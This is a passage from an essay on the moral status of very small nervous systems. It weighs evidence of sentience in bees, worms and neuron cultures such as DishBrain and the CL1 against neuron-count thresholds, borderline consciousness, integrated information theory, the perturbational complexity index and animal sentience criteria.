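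Even the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, can balance an attraction against a danger. Gibbons and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Shinkai and colleagues, who placed an attractive smell on the far side of a barrier of copper, which worms avoid. Some mutant worms reacted normally to the smell or the copper alone but made unusual choices when they met both. The genes responsible act in a single pair of neurons.

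If so few cells can make this kind of trade-off, the trade-off alone is weak evidence of feeling. The bees' task was harder because they had to remember which colour meant heat, whereas the worms could respond directly to what they sensed. Someone who defends the criteria can therefore accept the bees' trade-off as evidence and reject the worms', but the distinction then depends on memory, not on the trade-off.

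### What missing evidence means

Most of the gaps in the evidence on crustaceans are due to a lack of research. Birch and colleagues found no group of crustaceans, or of octopuses and their relatives, that clearly failed any of the criteria. Where their confidence was low, the studies were few or poor. For penaeid shrimps, which people farm in large numbers, they had high confidence only about nociceptors, because hardly anyone had studied the other criteria. They also point out that the government chose these animals for review because their sentience already seemed plausible.

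An animal can only pass a test that somebody has run, so the grading scheme favours popular laboratory species. The design of a test matters too. Elwood describes an experiment in which shore crabs could choose between two dark shelters and received shocks in one of them. The crabs learned to switch to the safe one. In a similar experiment, a barrier let them reach only one shelter at a time, and they did not seem to tell the two apart. Someone who saw only the second result would underestimate what crabs can learn.

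Neglect is a less convincing explanation for the worm, one of the most studied animals in biology. Few studies of it were about pain, though, and its body rules out some of the tests. The worm has no limbs to groom a wound with, so its failure to groom one is not evidence that it feels nothing.

### The New York Declaration

In April 2024, dozens of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It states that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect these animals. The 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness named mammals, birds and octopuses, but not fish or insects.

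The newer declaration is evidence of what researchers believe, but it reports no new tests on animals. Birch was one of its organisers, so its agreement with his criteria is not independent support for them. A "realistic possibility" is a low standard, and the declaration concerns conscious experience in general rather than sentience.

### Could all of this happen without feeling?

Any of these behaviours could, in principle, occur without feeling. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key criticises the assumption that fish must feel pain because they react to harmful stimuli. The eight criteria require more than a reaction, but the problem remains. People learn some simple associations unconsciously, and engineers could program a robot to weigh damage against reward.

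Researchers have similar doubts about other signs of feeling in insects. Bumblebees are more willing to approach an ambiguous signal after an unexpected sip of sugar, and some scientists see this as something like optimism. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests the simpler explanation that the sugar increases the bees' motivation to feed.

Defenders of the method reply that several markers together are much stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose we start with a 1% probability that bees are sentient, and that each marker is three times as likely in a sentient animal as in one that feels nothing. Finding five independent markers in bees would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to about 71%. But if all five result from one feature, such as a flexible central brain, they count as a single marker and the probability rises only to about 3%.

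The markers are much stronger evidence of sentience if they are independent of one another. In her foreword to the review by Birch and colleagues, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asks whether some criteria tend to occur together, such as the two that involve painkillers. Natural selection might also produce some of the markers without any feeling, because an animal that felt nothing would still benefit from weighing risks, learning from injuries and cleaning wounds. However, honeybees learn to avoid harm but do not seek out morphine, which would be surprising if a single ability produced every marker.

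Another reply is to look for abilities that seem to require awareness in people. Birch and colleagues consider trace conditioning and learning that a rule has been reversed more closely linked to sentience than simple association. This is a sensible way to choose markers, but it assumes that abilities which require awareness in humans also require it in insects.

A thorough sceptic can reject all of these inferences, but we also rely on behaviour and anatomy to infer that mice feel pain. Key accepts pain in mice but not in fish because of the structure view, so his distinction is only as strong as the argument that pain requires a cortex.

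### What bees would imply for a threshold

If bees are sentient, and sentience makes a being a moral patient, then any minimum number of neurons for moral status can be no higher than the number in a bee. A bee has just under a million neurons, about a seventieth of the number in a mouse. If an animal failed a behavioural test for sentience, that would not show that the minimum is above its neuron count, because it might have enough neurons but the wrong circuits.

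Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that bees are sentient should also think there is at least a 30% chance that the neuron threshold for sentience, if one exists, is below a million. The chance may be higher, because bees could have enough neurons and still lack something else that sentience requires.

If bees are sentient, the earlier estimates of whether a CL1 has enough neurons also change. With the mouse as the upper limit for the threshold, the chance that a CL1 had enough was 0.3% if every value was equally likely, and 68% if every tenfold range was equally likely. A bee has about 960,000 neurons, and using that as the upper limit raises the chances to 21% and 89%. The two assumptions still give very different answers, but even the lower chance is no longer negligible.

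Good evidence that fruit flies are sentient would put any neuron threshold for sentience below the CL1's 200,000 neurons. A low neuron count would no longer be a reason to dismiss the device, although it might lack everything else that makes a fly a candidate. Similar evidence for the worm would put the threshold at 302 neurons or lower, and hardly any animal with a nervous system would fall below it.

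## The view that consciousness fades without a lower limit

On the fourth view, smaller nervous systems have less consciousness, but all of them have some. One motivation for this view is the evidence that ever smaller animals can feel. The usual argument for it uses the earlier example of a surgeon who removes a mouse's neurons one at a time.

### The argument from small steps

A mouse with all 71 million of its neurons can feel. It also seems that if a mouse can feel with n neurons, it can still feel with n − 1, because losing one neuron is too small a change to end all feeling. But if we apply this rule 71 million times, we conclude that a mouse with no neurons can feel, which is absurd, so the rule must fail somewhere. If there is a threshold at five million neurons, the rule fails there, and it is hard to see why losing that neuron should matter so much more than losing the one before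 it. If consciousness instead fades without a lower limit, the rule fails only at the last neuron, when so little feeling is left that its loss is no mystery.

Despite this argument, consciousness could have a lower limit, provided that the limit is blurred or that we cannot find it. Similarly, a man with three hairs is bald, even though pulling out a single hair never makes anyone bald.

### A line nobody can find

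Some philosophers think that even words like "bald" have exact limits, which nobody can know. If they are right, removing one particular neuron would end the mouse's feeling, although no measurement would reveal which one. This view answers the argument because it allows a limit to exist even if it seems arbitrary.

If consciousness stops abruptly at an unknown number of neurons, the effect on someone deciding how to treat a small brain is much the same as if it faded gradually. Each removal of neurons makes it slightly less likely that a mouse can still feel, even though the feeling would stop all at once.

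*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) argues against the claim that consciousness switches on at a special point in nature. On that view, a growing brain might become conscious the way cooling water freezes, suddenly and with little change beforehand. But many properties of water change together when it freezes. If consciousness arrived like that, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change with it. These changes are often gradual or happen at different times, both when people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia and when we compare species. A defender could say that consciousness switches on while everything else stays almost the same, but then consciousness would hardly affect what an animal does, and behaviour would no longer be good evidence of it.

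Another possibility is that consciousness begins with the smallest possible amount. Schwitzgebel compares this to money, since having one cent is almost the same as having nothing, but still definitely different. We can imagine a visual field that shrinks to a single grey dot before it disappears, but it is hard to find an animal that experiences only the dot. A lizard can see a complicated scene, so if it is conscious at all, it probably experiences some of the detail. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails. We must either accept that some animal with rich senses has almost no experience, or look for the minimum in much simpler things. People who hold the fourth view choose the simpler things, and it is hard for them to justify neurons as the lower limit.

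### Borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel thinks that consciousness, like baldness, has borderline cases. Most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. None of these theories gives a reason to expect that consciousness begins at an exact point.

A creature is borderline in this sense if it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that it experiences anything, and no further discovery would settle the matter. A creature with a faint experience is not borderline, because a faint experience is definitely an experience. As the surgeon works, the mouse would pass from definitely conscious to borderline and then to definitely not conscious, possibly with many neurons left. Schwitzgebel suggests land snails and slugs as possible borderline cases if consciousness requires flexible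 learning, but does not insist on any example.

His account explains why the small steps feel arbitrary without giving every neuron some consciousness, but it leaves the moral question open. If sentience makes a being a moral patient, a borderline sentient being would presumably be a borderline moral patient. Calling such a being "1% likely to be sentient" would misleadingly suggest a hidden fact we might one day discover.

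The word "conscious" could be unclear for another reason. David Papineau imagines people who have a word for whale oil and later come across a petroleum product that looks and works the same. They never had to distinguish what the oil is made of from what it does, so there may be no answer to whether their word covers the new product. It might be similarly unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a kind of brain tissue or to the work that the tissue does. Chin (2015) defends a similar view in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*. A neural culture has the tissue but does little of the work, so for this reason it could be unclear whether the culture is conscious even if we knew everything about its activity. Schwitzgebel is less convinced that this kind of unclarity exists.

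### Could consciousness be all or nothing?

Many philosophers find borderline consciousness impossible to imagine. When we try to picture a state between having an experience and having none, we picture either a dim experience or nothing. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Michael Antony argued that if our idea of consciousness is both sharp and correct, then common versions of several leading theories are false. They equate or link consciousness, which would then have no borderline cases, with complex physical properties that do have them.

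Schwitzgebel replies that the test of imagination is unfair. Imagining a state from the inside means imagining what it is like to be in it, but there is nothing definite that it is like to be in a borderline state. Nobody can hold 3i pebbles either, and that is no objection to imaginary numbers. We can also be wrong about which distinctions are sharp. People once thought that everything was either alive or not, but biologists now accept viruses as borderline cases.

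Michael Tye agrees that consciousness must be vague if it depends on ordinary brain states, but also that it cannot be vague. According to *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he resolves this by proposing that the basic particles of matter already have a simple consciousness without any content. A larger system inherits it only if its parts form representations that are ready to guide action. A rock has no such representations, so it is not conscious even though its particles are.

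The reviewer objects that Tye's problem comes back, because it can be unclear whether a system has representations of the right kind. For example, people could argue forever about whether the firing of the DishBrain culture represented the ball in a way that guided action. If such cases exist, Tye must draw a sharp line through them, and it looks as arbitrary as the one the surgeon was looking for.

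### Integrated information theory and size

We cannot use any of these arguments to work out how much consciousness a particular brain has. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, is meant to make that possible. It starts from experience and works back to the brain. Every experience is informative, because it differs from countless others that the person could have had. It is also integrated, because someone who looks at a red ball cannot split the experience into one of redness and a separate one of roundness. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that it combines information with integration.

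The theory's measure of this is called phi. In simplified form, we first work out how much the present state of the whole system tells us about its own past and future states. We then cut the system in two, so that no signals pass between the halves, and work out how much the separate halves tell us. The difference is what the whole adds:

phi = the smallest value, over all possible cuts, of (information in the whole − information in the separate parts)

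The formula uses the cut that does the least damage because a system is only as integrated as its weakest join. A digital camera's sensor, for example, may have a million light detectors and an enormous number of possible states, but the detectors do not affect one another. Cutting the sensor in half loses nothing, so its phi is zero.

The same reasoning explains why a small system can have more phi than a large one. If 200,000 neurons are wired as 100,000 separate pairs, each pair may have a tiny phi, but the phi of the whole is zero because a cut between pairs breaks no connections. Four neurons that all affect one another can have more phi, since every cut breaks some of their connections. Phi is also zero if signals run in only one direction, however many neurons they pass through. Defenders of the theory use this reasoning to explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute so little to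 experience.

Neuron count therefore limits how much phi a system can have but doesn't determine how much it has. A CL1 culture probably has some phi, because its neurons connect in loops. But cultures also tend to fire in coordinated bursts, and a network whose neurons mostly fire together has few distinct states, so its phi may be low. Nobody can calculate the actual value, because that would require comparing the possible ways to divide the network, and even the worm's 302 neurons can be split into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways.

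IIT still differs from most theories in what it implies for such devices. Lavazza (2020) explains in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* that IIT does not require a body, senses or contact with the world, and that its defenders point to dreams as experiences a brain has when it is almost cut off from its surroundings. Global workspace theory also allows consciousness without constant input, but it requires long connections that spread information across the brain. Lavazza considers consciousness in today's organoids extremely unlikely on that theory, because an organoid a few millimetres wide has no room for connections centimetres long. If absolute length matters, though, the requirement would also exclude bees, whose whole brain is a few millimetres across. A defender of the workspace could reply that the connections must be long relative to the brain.

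### Objections to the theory and the 2025 test

In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates could have more phi than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. He took this as a reason to reject the theory. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious and concluded that we should distrust our intuitions about grids.

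Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised another problem in 2019. For any network with loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that gives the same responses to the same inputs. The network without loops must have a phi of zero, even though the original may have a high phi. Since the two behave identically, it is unclear what behaviour could confirm the theory. For the same reason, a culture's skill at Pong cannot settle whether it is conscious according to IIT.

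In April 2025, *Nature* published the Cogitate Consortium's direct test of IIT against global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance, and laboratories with no stake in either ran the experiments. They used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people viewing faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Both theories failed on at least one important prediction. According to IIT, areas at the back of the cortex should stay active and synchronized for as long as the person sees the picture. The researchers found activity there that lasted as long as the picture, but not the lasting synchrony. According to global workspace theory, the front of the cortex should carry the content of the experience, with one surge of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. The front carried some of the content, such as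 whether the picture showed a face, but not all of it, and the second surge was mostly missing.

The experiment tested where and when conscious activity occurs in human brains. Nobody calculated phi, so the result is weak evidence about IIT's claim that any system with some phi has some experience, which is the claim that matters for small systems. Many researchers are hostile to that claim. In 2023, after the first results of the experiment became public, 124 of them signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Others who doubt the theory thought the label was unfair.

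### The perturbational complexity index

Researchers cannot calculate phi for a brain, but they have a practical test inspired by the same idea, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). A magnetic coil beside the head sends a brief pulse into one patch of the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads. The researchers average the responses to many pulses to remove activity that the pulse did not cause, then turn the result into a grid of ones and zeros. Each row is a place in the cortex, each column is a moment in time, and a one means the pulse had a clear effect at that place and moment.

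An algorithm like those that compress computer files goes through the grid and counts the distinct patterns it needs to describe it. The score is

PCI = (c × log₂L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H corrects for the share of ones. H is 1 if half the entries are ones and lower otherwise. A random grid is almost impossible to compress and scores close to 1. With 10,000 entries, half of them ones, this takes about 750 patterns, while a score of 0.31 takes about 230.

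Lavazza and Massimini (2018), in *Cerebral organoids*, describe two ways to get a low score. The response may stay near the site of the pulse, which suggests that the parts of the brain are not communicating. It may also spread widely but look the same everywhere, which suggests that the parts are not doing different things. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place. A culture that responded to every pulse with one big burst would score low because its response would look the same everywhere.

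Researchers calibrated the index on people who could report afterwards whether they had experienced anything. In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.31 correctly separated conscious from unconscious conditions in all 150 people in their reference group. It then identified 36 of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, reports the ranges from an earlier study:

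| Patients | PCI |
|---|---|
| Vegetative state | Below 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious, or recovering from that state | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Locked-in (awake and aware but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The index is useful because it does not depend on what a patient can see, understand or do. Organoids cannot speak or move, so Lavazza and Massimini suggest that researchers could develop a version for them, perhaps using light to stimulate the cells and imaging to record their activity. They propose to start with human adults who are awake, asleep, dreaming or under anaesthesia, then move on to newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids. They admit that validating such an index and choosing a cut-off would be difficult.

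That difficulty may be fatal to the proposal. The human cut-off is trustworthy because people woke up and said what they had experienced. No newborn, mouse or organoid can do this, so each step in the proposed sequence makes it harder to find out whether the index is wrong. Some results are hard to check even in adults. In the study by Casarotto and colleagues, 9 of 43 patients who seemed to be in a vegetative state scored above the cut-off. They may have been conscious and unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them, and in most such cases there is no way to tell.

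Complexity might also indicate consciousness only in a brain that already has everything else consciousness requires. A car's engine speed indicates how fast the car is going in a given gear, but an engine on a workbench can run at the same speed without moving a car. Researchers have adapted the index to slices of ferret cortex and raised the score with drugs that make the slice's activity resemble that of a waking brain, but few people would conclude that the slice became conscious.

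A more basic problem is the small number of electrodes. The grid for a human brain covers the whole cortex, whereas a FinalSpark organoid has eight electrodes and a CL1 has about 60. A score from so few would depend heavily on their placement. There is no reason to expect a score of 0.31 to mean the same thing on such a grid, or to indicate anything about experience. The index could still show whether one culture responds in more complex ways than another.

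### If single neurons have experience

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world, so that even very simple things have some of it. It removes the surgeon's problem because there is no point at which experience begins. Some philosophers accept it for this reason, since they find borderline consciousness inconceivable and any sharp line between conscious and unconscious things arbitrary.

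IIT is close to panpsychism, but it gives experience only to some systems. These include very simple ones, but not a camera sensor or a heap of sand as a whole. Most panpsychists also deny that every collection of conscious things is itself conscious, since otherwise a shoe and the moon would together have an experience. They therefore need to say which collections qualify, and Schwitzgebel points out that they again have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. For 200,000 neurons on a chip, they would need to say whether the neurons' tiny experiences ever form a larger one.

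If panpsychism is true and each neuron has some experience of its own, then every neural culture and organoid contains experience, however small it is. This tells us almost nothing about how to treat them. A neuron's experience might have no valence. Firing might feel like something without feeling good or bad, and nothing in the theory implies that a random pulse after a missed ball is unpleasant. The experience might also be so slight that a million such experiences would matter less than a mouse's itch. Adding up the neurons' experiences gives a moral weight proportional to neuron count only if each neuron's experience matters equally, which the theory gives no reason to assume.

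Most versions of panpsychism attribute consciousness to more than neurons. If electrons are conscious, so are those in the CL1's metal contacts and nutrient fluid, and in the kidney cells that served as a control for DishBrain. To explain why the neurons deserve more concern than the fluid, a panpsychist has to say what is special about their arrangement or behaviour. Proponents of the structure and behaviour views already disagree about this, so panpsychism does not settle their dispute.

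### Kreitmair's argument against degrees

All versions of the fourth view make it natural to match protection to the degree of consciousness. If an organoid has a little consciousness, it has a little moral status, so researchers owe it a little protection, and they could use an index like the PCI to determine how much. Kreitmair calls this picture neat but rejects it.

She objects that consciousness does not come in degrees. Either there is something it is like to be in a state or there is not. One experience can be brighter, clearer or more varied than another, but these are differences in what the experiences contain. She cites the observation that a sighted person may be conscious of more than a blind person without being more conscious. If consciousness has no degrees, moral status cannot depend on them.

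Kreitmair proposes that the moral status a being gets from consciousness depends on how many different experiences it can have and how complex they are. If one creature can experience only light or dark and another can have a thousand different experiences, both are conscious to the same extent, but she thinks the death of the second would be a greater loss, even if neither could ever act. To apply this to an organoid, researchers would have to know what its experiences were like. They cannot learn this from a PCI score, because it reduces the whole response to one number, and she doubts that they could learn it from other measures of brain activity. She concludes that researchers will have to decide on protections in another way, probably by judging how much risk they should tolerate of being wrong about an organoid's moral status.

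One reply is that consciousness does have degrees. Schwitzgebel suggests that definitely conscious states could differ in how vivid they are or how widely the brain shares them, and that the weaker ones could be closer to the borderline. He does not want his case to depend on this, and Kreitmair could say that vividness is only another difference in content.

A better reply accepts that consciousness is all or nothing but holds that moral status can still come in degrees, because the contents of experience do. Kreitmair's own proposal ranks beings by the contents of their experience. As the surgeon removes neurons, the mouse might lose colours, memories and shades of pain long before it lost its last experience. On her account, its moral status would fall with each loss. Her argument therefore counts against measuring moral status with a single score, but not against the idea that smaller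 brains can matter less.

Kreitmair's choice of which contents to count is also open to doubt. On her view, a creature that can see a thousand shades of grey and doesn't care which it sees has more moral status than one that can feel only agony or relief, although only the second can be hurt. She considers giving extra weight to valence but thinks this may be premature, since pain might be less bad for a creature with no sense of time passing. But if a being is a moral patient because it is sentient, the important differences are in how good or bad its experiences can feel. These can come in degrees even if consciousness does not, because a mild ache and severe pain are both fully conscious.

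## Whether the animal comparison holds for neurons in a dish

People who think that a biological computer might be a moral patient usually compare it with an animal. One version of the argument starts from the mouse:

1. Mice are sentient.
2. What makes a mouse sentient is neural activity of a certain amount or kind.
3. A device made of living neurons could have neural activity of that amount or kind.
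4. Therefore, such a device could be sentient.

Almost everyone accepts premise 1. Premise 2 does not specify whether the amount or the kind of activity matters, and the argument works only if premise 3 uses the same measure. A company might one day grow 71 million neurons, as many as a mouse has, but this would make premise 3 true only if the measure is amount. The conclusion is also easy to overstate, because "could be sentient" may mean that sentience is likely or only that nothing rules it out.

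Another version starts from smaller animals:

1. A fruit fly may be sentient.
2. A CL1 has more neurons than a fruit fly.
3. Therefore, a CL1 may be sentient.

This conclusion does not follow, because the argument only answers the objection that a CL1 has too few neurons. A culture can have more neurons than a fly without those neurons being organized like a fly's brain. The argument needs the further premise that the culture shares whatever else makes the fly sentient.

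| Supporters of | On premise 2, about the mouse | On premise 3, about devices | On the argument from the fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number view | Accept it, and think the amount matters | Accept it for a large enough device | Accept it |
| The structure view | Accept it, and think the kind matters | Accept it only for a device with the right circuits | Reject it, because the culture lacks the fly's circuits |
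| The behaviour view | Can leave it open | Want evidence from tests | Reject it until the culture shows markers of its own |
| Degrees without a lower limit | Accept it | Think existing devices already have a little consciousness | Accept it, but cannot say how much the culture matters |

All of them can accept that the right amount or kind of neural activity is enough for sentience. But a mouse also has a body that it must feed and protect, and its feelings may depend on that body. If they do, premise 2 is incomplete, and a device could match the mouse's neural activity without being sentient.

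### No nociceptors, no body and no behaviour

*Neural Organoids* (2026), a paper in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, argues that organoids differ too much from sentient animals for the comparison to be valid. Most of the argument also applies to flat cultures. A mouse brain has 29 main classes of neurons, divided into 315 subclasses that cluster in particular regions. It also has about 34 million cells that are not neurons. Even mature cortical organoids have far fewer neurons and a much simpler structure.

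The paper then applies the eight criteria for animal sentience. A cortical organoid has no nociceptors or other sensory cells, so it cannot have pathways from nociceptors to the regions that integrate the senses. The abstract also lists sensory integration as missing, but the main argument makes an exception for it. The behavioural criteria do not apply because an organoid cannot move, so it cannot guard a wound or choose a safer place.

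This last point is weaker for a biological computer. A culture's firing can move a paddle or steer a simulated agent, and *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports on a robot that living neurons help to control. These systems have something like behaviour, although software sets which firing produces which movement.

*Neural Organoids* also argues that a culture's output getting closer to what the researchers want does not imply that the culture feels anything. It says that even an organoid that learned to give itself a painkiller would be sentient only in the broad sense of responding to stimuli.

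When an injured mouse seeks out a painkiller, researchers treat this as some of the best evidence that it feels pain. Anyone who dismisses the same behaviour in an organoid has to explain the difference. One explanation is that the mouse has an injury and nerves that carry signals from it to the brain, so pain relief is a likely reason for its choice. But engineers choose the signals and feedback an organoid receives, and they could train it to release salt water as easily as morphine.

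### The eight criteria applied to a culture

The table applies the criteria to a flat culture like those in DishBrain and the CL1. "Failed" means the culture lacks something the criterion requires. "Inapplicable" means it could neither pass nor fail, and "untested" means a test is conceivable but nobody appears to have run one.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Failed | The cells are of the types found in the cortex, which do not include nociceptors |
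| Brain regions that integrate the senses | Failed | The culture is a single layer without distinct brain regions, and only one kind of signal reaches it |
| Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Failed | There are no nociceptors for the pathways to start from |
| Response to painkillers | Untested | Researchers could check whether a painkiller changes the response to a harmful stimulus |
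| Motivational trade-offs | Untested | Researchers could make a culture accept an unwelcome signal to gain something else |
| Flexible self-protection | Inapplicable | There is no body to guard or groom |
| Associative learning | Untested | Cultures adjust to feedback, but nobody has shown that the feedback is harmful |
| Seeking painkillers | Untested | Researchers could let a culture's firing control the release of a drug |

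The culture therefore meets none of the criteria at present. If it met all four untested criteria, the evidence would count as "substantial", the same grade as for hermit crabs. If we also granted it sensory integration, as *Neural Organoids* does for organoids, it would meet five criteria and the grade would be "strong". But the grading scheme was designed for animals, and a culture that met only the behavioural criteria would be a very different case from a crab.

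Existing cultures come closest to meeting the associative learning criterion, since the DishBrain cultures improved only when a miss had consequences. But the criterion concerns learning about harmful stimuli. When researchers test an animal with acid or heat, they know from other evidence that these damage tissue and make nociceptors fire. They have no such evidence that the unpredictable pulses delivered after a miss harm a culture.

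A painkiller test on a neuron culture would be hard to interpret. Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, says in New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers* that drugs can affect neurons playing a game very differently from idle ones. A drug could therefore change a culture's play simply by changing how its neurons fire. In mice, researchers can separate pain relief from a drug's other effects by comparing injured animals with uninjured ones, but with a culture they would first have to establish what counts as an injury.

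### Islands of awareness

The absence of a behaviour is evidence against sentience only if a sentient being would be likely to show it. A culture, like the worm, has nothing to groom a wound with, so its failure to groom one should not change our estimate of how likely it is to be sentient. An untested criterion should not change that estimate either. Only the three failures could lower it, and they are weaker evidence than they seem.

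Brain tissue has no nociceptors, which is why surgeons can operate on an awake patient's brain after numbing the scalp. But a brain can have unpleasant experiences, such as grief and fear, without signals from nociceptors. The lack of nociceptors in a culture is therefore good evidence that it does not feel bodily pain, but weaker evidence that it feels nothing bad.

Brains can also stay conscious when they lose contact with the world. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, describe several examples. A brainstem injury can leave a fully conscious person able only to blink and move their eyes up and down, and some patients lose even those movements. At certain doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the surroundings, yet it can cause vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the most severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve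 disease, patients can seem brain-dead, yet some later remember being vividly conscious.

Bayne and colleagues ask whether consciousness could survive complete isolation. They define an island of awareness as a conscious system that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot express its experiences through movement. One possible example is a brain outside its skull. Vrselja and colleagues removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and restored some cell functions for several hours. They saw spontaneous activity at synapses but no brain-wide activity, possibly because the fluid they used suppressed it.

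Another possible island is a half of the brain that surgeons have disconnected to treat severe epilepsy. They cut its links to the other half and the brainstem but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious because the other half still works, but cannot tell anyone whether the disconnected half feels anything. A later study by a team that included Bayne, Seth and Massimini found sleep-like activity in disconnected cortex, according to Neuroscience News. This makes waking experience there less likely but doesn't rule out dreamlike experience, since people dream during some stages of sleep.

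Organoids are the third possibility, and experiments on isolated pieces of cortex suggest how they might behave. Timofeev and colleagues found that a piece measuring 10 by 6 millimetres became active only about once every 10 to 30 seconds, while one measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second, like those of dreamless sleep. The amount of tissue can affect the kind of activity it produces, so the number and structure views are not completely separate.

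The slow waves may occur because the isolated tissue no longer receives signals from the thalamus and the systems that keep a brain awake. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace these signals. If the signals only keep the cortex active, such stimulation might restore consciousness. If the midbrain helps to produce experience, as Merker thinks, stimulating the cortex would not be enough. A CL1 stimulates its neurons, but nobody has shown that its pulses make them behave like a waking cortex.

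### Does a brain need a body first?

All the people in these examples had conscious brains that developed in a body before they lost contact with the world. They had already learned what pain, sight and fear were. The examples show that consciousness can survive disconnection, but a culture has never had a body, so they don't show that consciousness could begin in a culture without any connection to the world.

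Bayne later took a more sceptical position. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue against organoid consciousness partly on the grounds that consciousness depends on embodiment, though they do not dispute that some types of organoids call for caution. By contrast, *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* calls it premature to dismiss the possibility on the grounds that organoids have simple structures and no body.

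The objection from embodiment applies most clearly to an organoid that receives no input and controls nothing. A CL1 culture receives signals that depend on its earlier activity, and Kagan tells New Atlas that a tight enough feedback loop can almost embody the cells in a simulated world. If a body is just something that connects action with sensation, a Pong paddle might be a very simple body, and a robot dog would be a better one.

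An animal's body has needs. A mouse that makes bad choices may starve or bleed, and its hunger and pain help it avoid this. A culture playing Pong receives the same nutrients whether it hits the ball or misses. Giving it a robot body would not change this unless the robot's condition affected the cells. Engineers could make the nutrient supply depend on performance, which would make the device more like an animal but could also harm the culture in a way that existing devices do not.

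### Could unpredictable feedback feel unpleasant?

In DishBrain, the burst of random pulses after a miss is the obvious candidate for an unpleasant experience. New Atlas calls the feedback a "reward/punishment scheme". Michigan Public's *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong* (2022) explains the theory behind it as the idea that brain cells "want" to predict what is going on around them. The theory does not require the cells to care about the result, though these words suggest that they do.

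In the free energy principle, surprise is a measure of how improbable a signal is, not an emotion. A signal with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. In a simplified version of DishBrain, all eight electrodes always pulse after a hit, so that signal has a probability of 1 and a surprise of 0. After a miss, each electrode pulses or stays silent at random, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns, each with a surprise of 8 bits.

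A living system cannot usually calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its input. According to the theory, it reduces a related quantity instead:

free energy = surprise + error

The error measures how far the system's current estimate of the causes is from the best possible estimate. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. A system can reduce free energy by improving its estimate, which reduces the error, or by acting in ways that lead to less surprising input. No estimate can make random pulses predictable, so a DishBrain culture can reduce surprise only by acting.

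A neuron culture can appear to play Pong without representing a ball or wanting to win. In *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neurons in a dish to play video games* (2026), Kagan says the cells looked like they were playing Pong "from our perspective not the cell's perspective".

One of DishBrain's results does not fit the simplest version of this account. Silence is easy to predict, so a culture should have little reason to avoid it. But cultures that received silence after a miss did better than those for which missing had no consequence. A similar, well-known objection to the principle is that an animal that wanted to avoid surprise could simply stay in a dark room. Defenders answer that animals have evolved to expect food and warmth, so they would find long periods of hunger in the dark very surprising.

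If this is right, states that are surprising for an animal often threaten its life, so it would make sense for them to feel bad. No such history connects random pulses with danger to a culture. Surprise and unpleasantness also occur separately in people, who enjoy unexpected jokes and can suffer from a steady, predictable toothache.

Some theorists propose that an experience feels good when prediction errors are falling and bad when they are rising. If they are right, four seconds of random pulses could be unpleasant for a culture that was already conscious. But the proposal assumes that there are experiences, so we would still need a reason to think that the culture has any.

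The cultures adjust to the signal, but this does not provide that reason. Rats with severed spinal cords can learn to keep a leg raised when lowering it brings a shock, even though the spinal neurons that control the leg are cut off from the brain. The program that Zhou and colleagues compared with their cultures also changes its choices to get better scores. Hardly anyone concludes from this that the severed cord or the program suffers.

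A better experiment would give cultures random and regular pulses of the same voltage and duration, so that only predictability differed. Researchers could then test whether a culture that had learned one way to avoid the random pulses would find another when the first stopped working. Finding one would be better evidence of a general tendency to avoid the signal, though still not evidence of feeling. Researchers could also test whether the tendency lasts. Hermit crabs behaved differently a day after receiving shocks, whereas the DishBrain cultures seemed to start over at each session.

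### Cockroaches, thermostats and bacteria

News reports often compare DishBrain with an insect. Medical Xpress' *'Sentient' brain cells in dish learn to play video game* (2022) likens DishBrain's 800,000 neurons to a bumblebee's brain. Kagan told Michigan Public that each culture had fewer cells than a cockroach's brain, and that anyone would be impressed to see a cockroach hit the ball twice as often as it missed.

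Kagan is comparing skill, and even then the comparison is generous to the culture. Hitting the ball two times out of three gives an average rally of only two hits. A cockroach would also have a much harder task. It would have to find the ball with its own senses, discover that its movements affected the paddle and coordinate its legs, whereas the culture was spared most of this work by the software.

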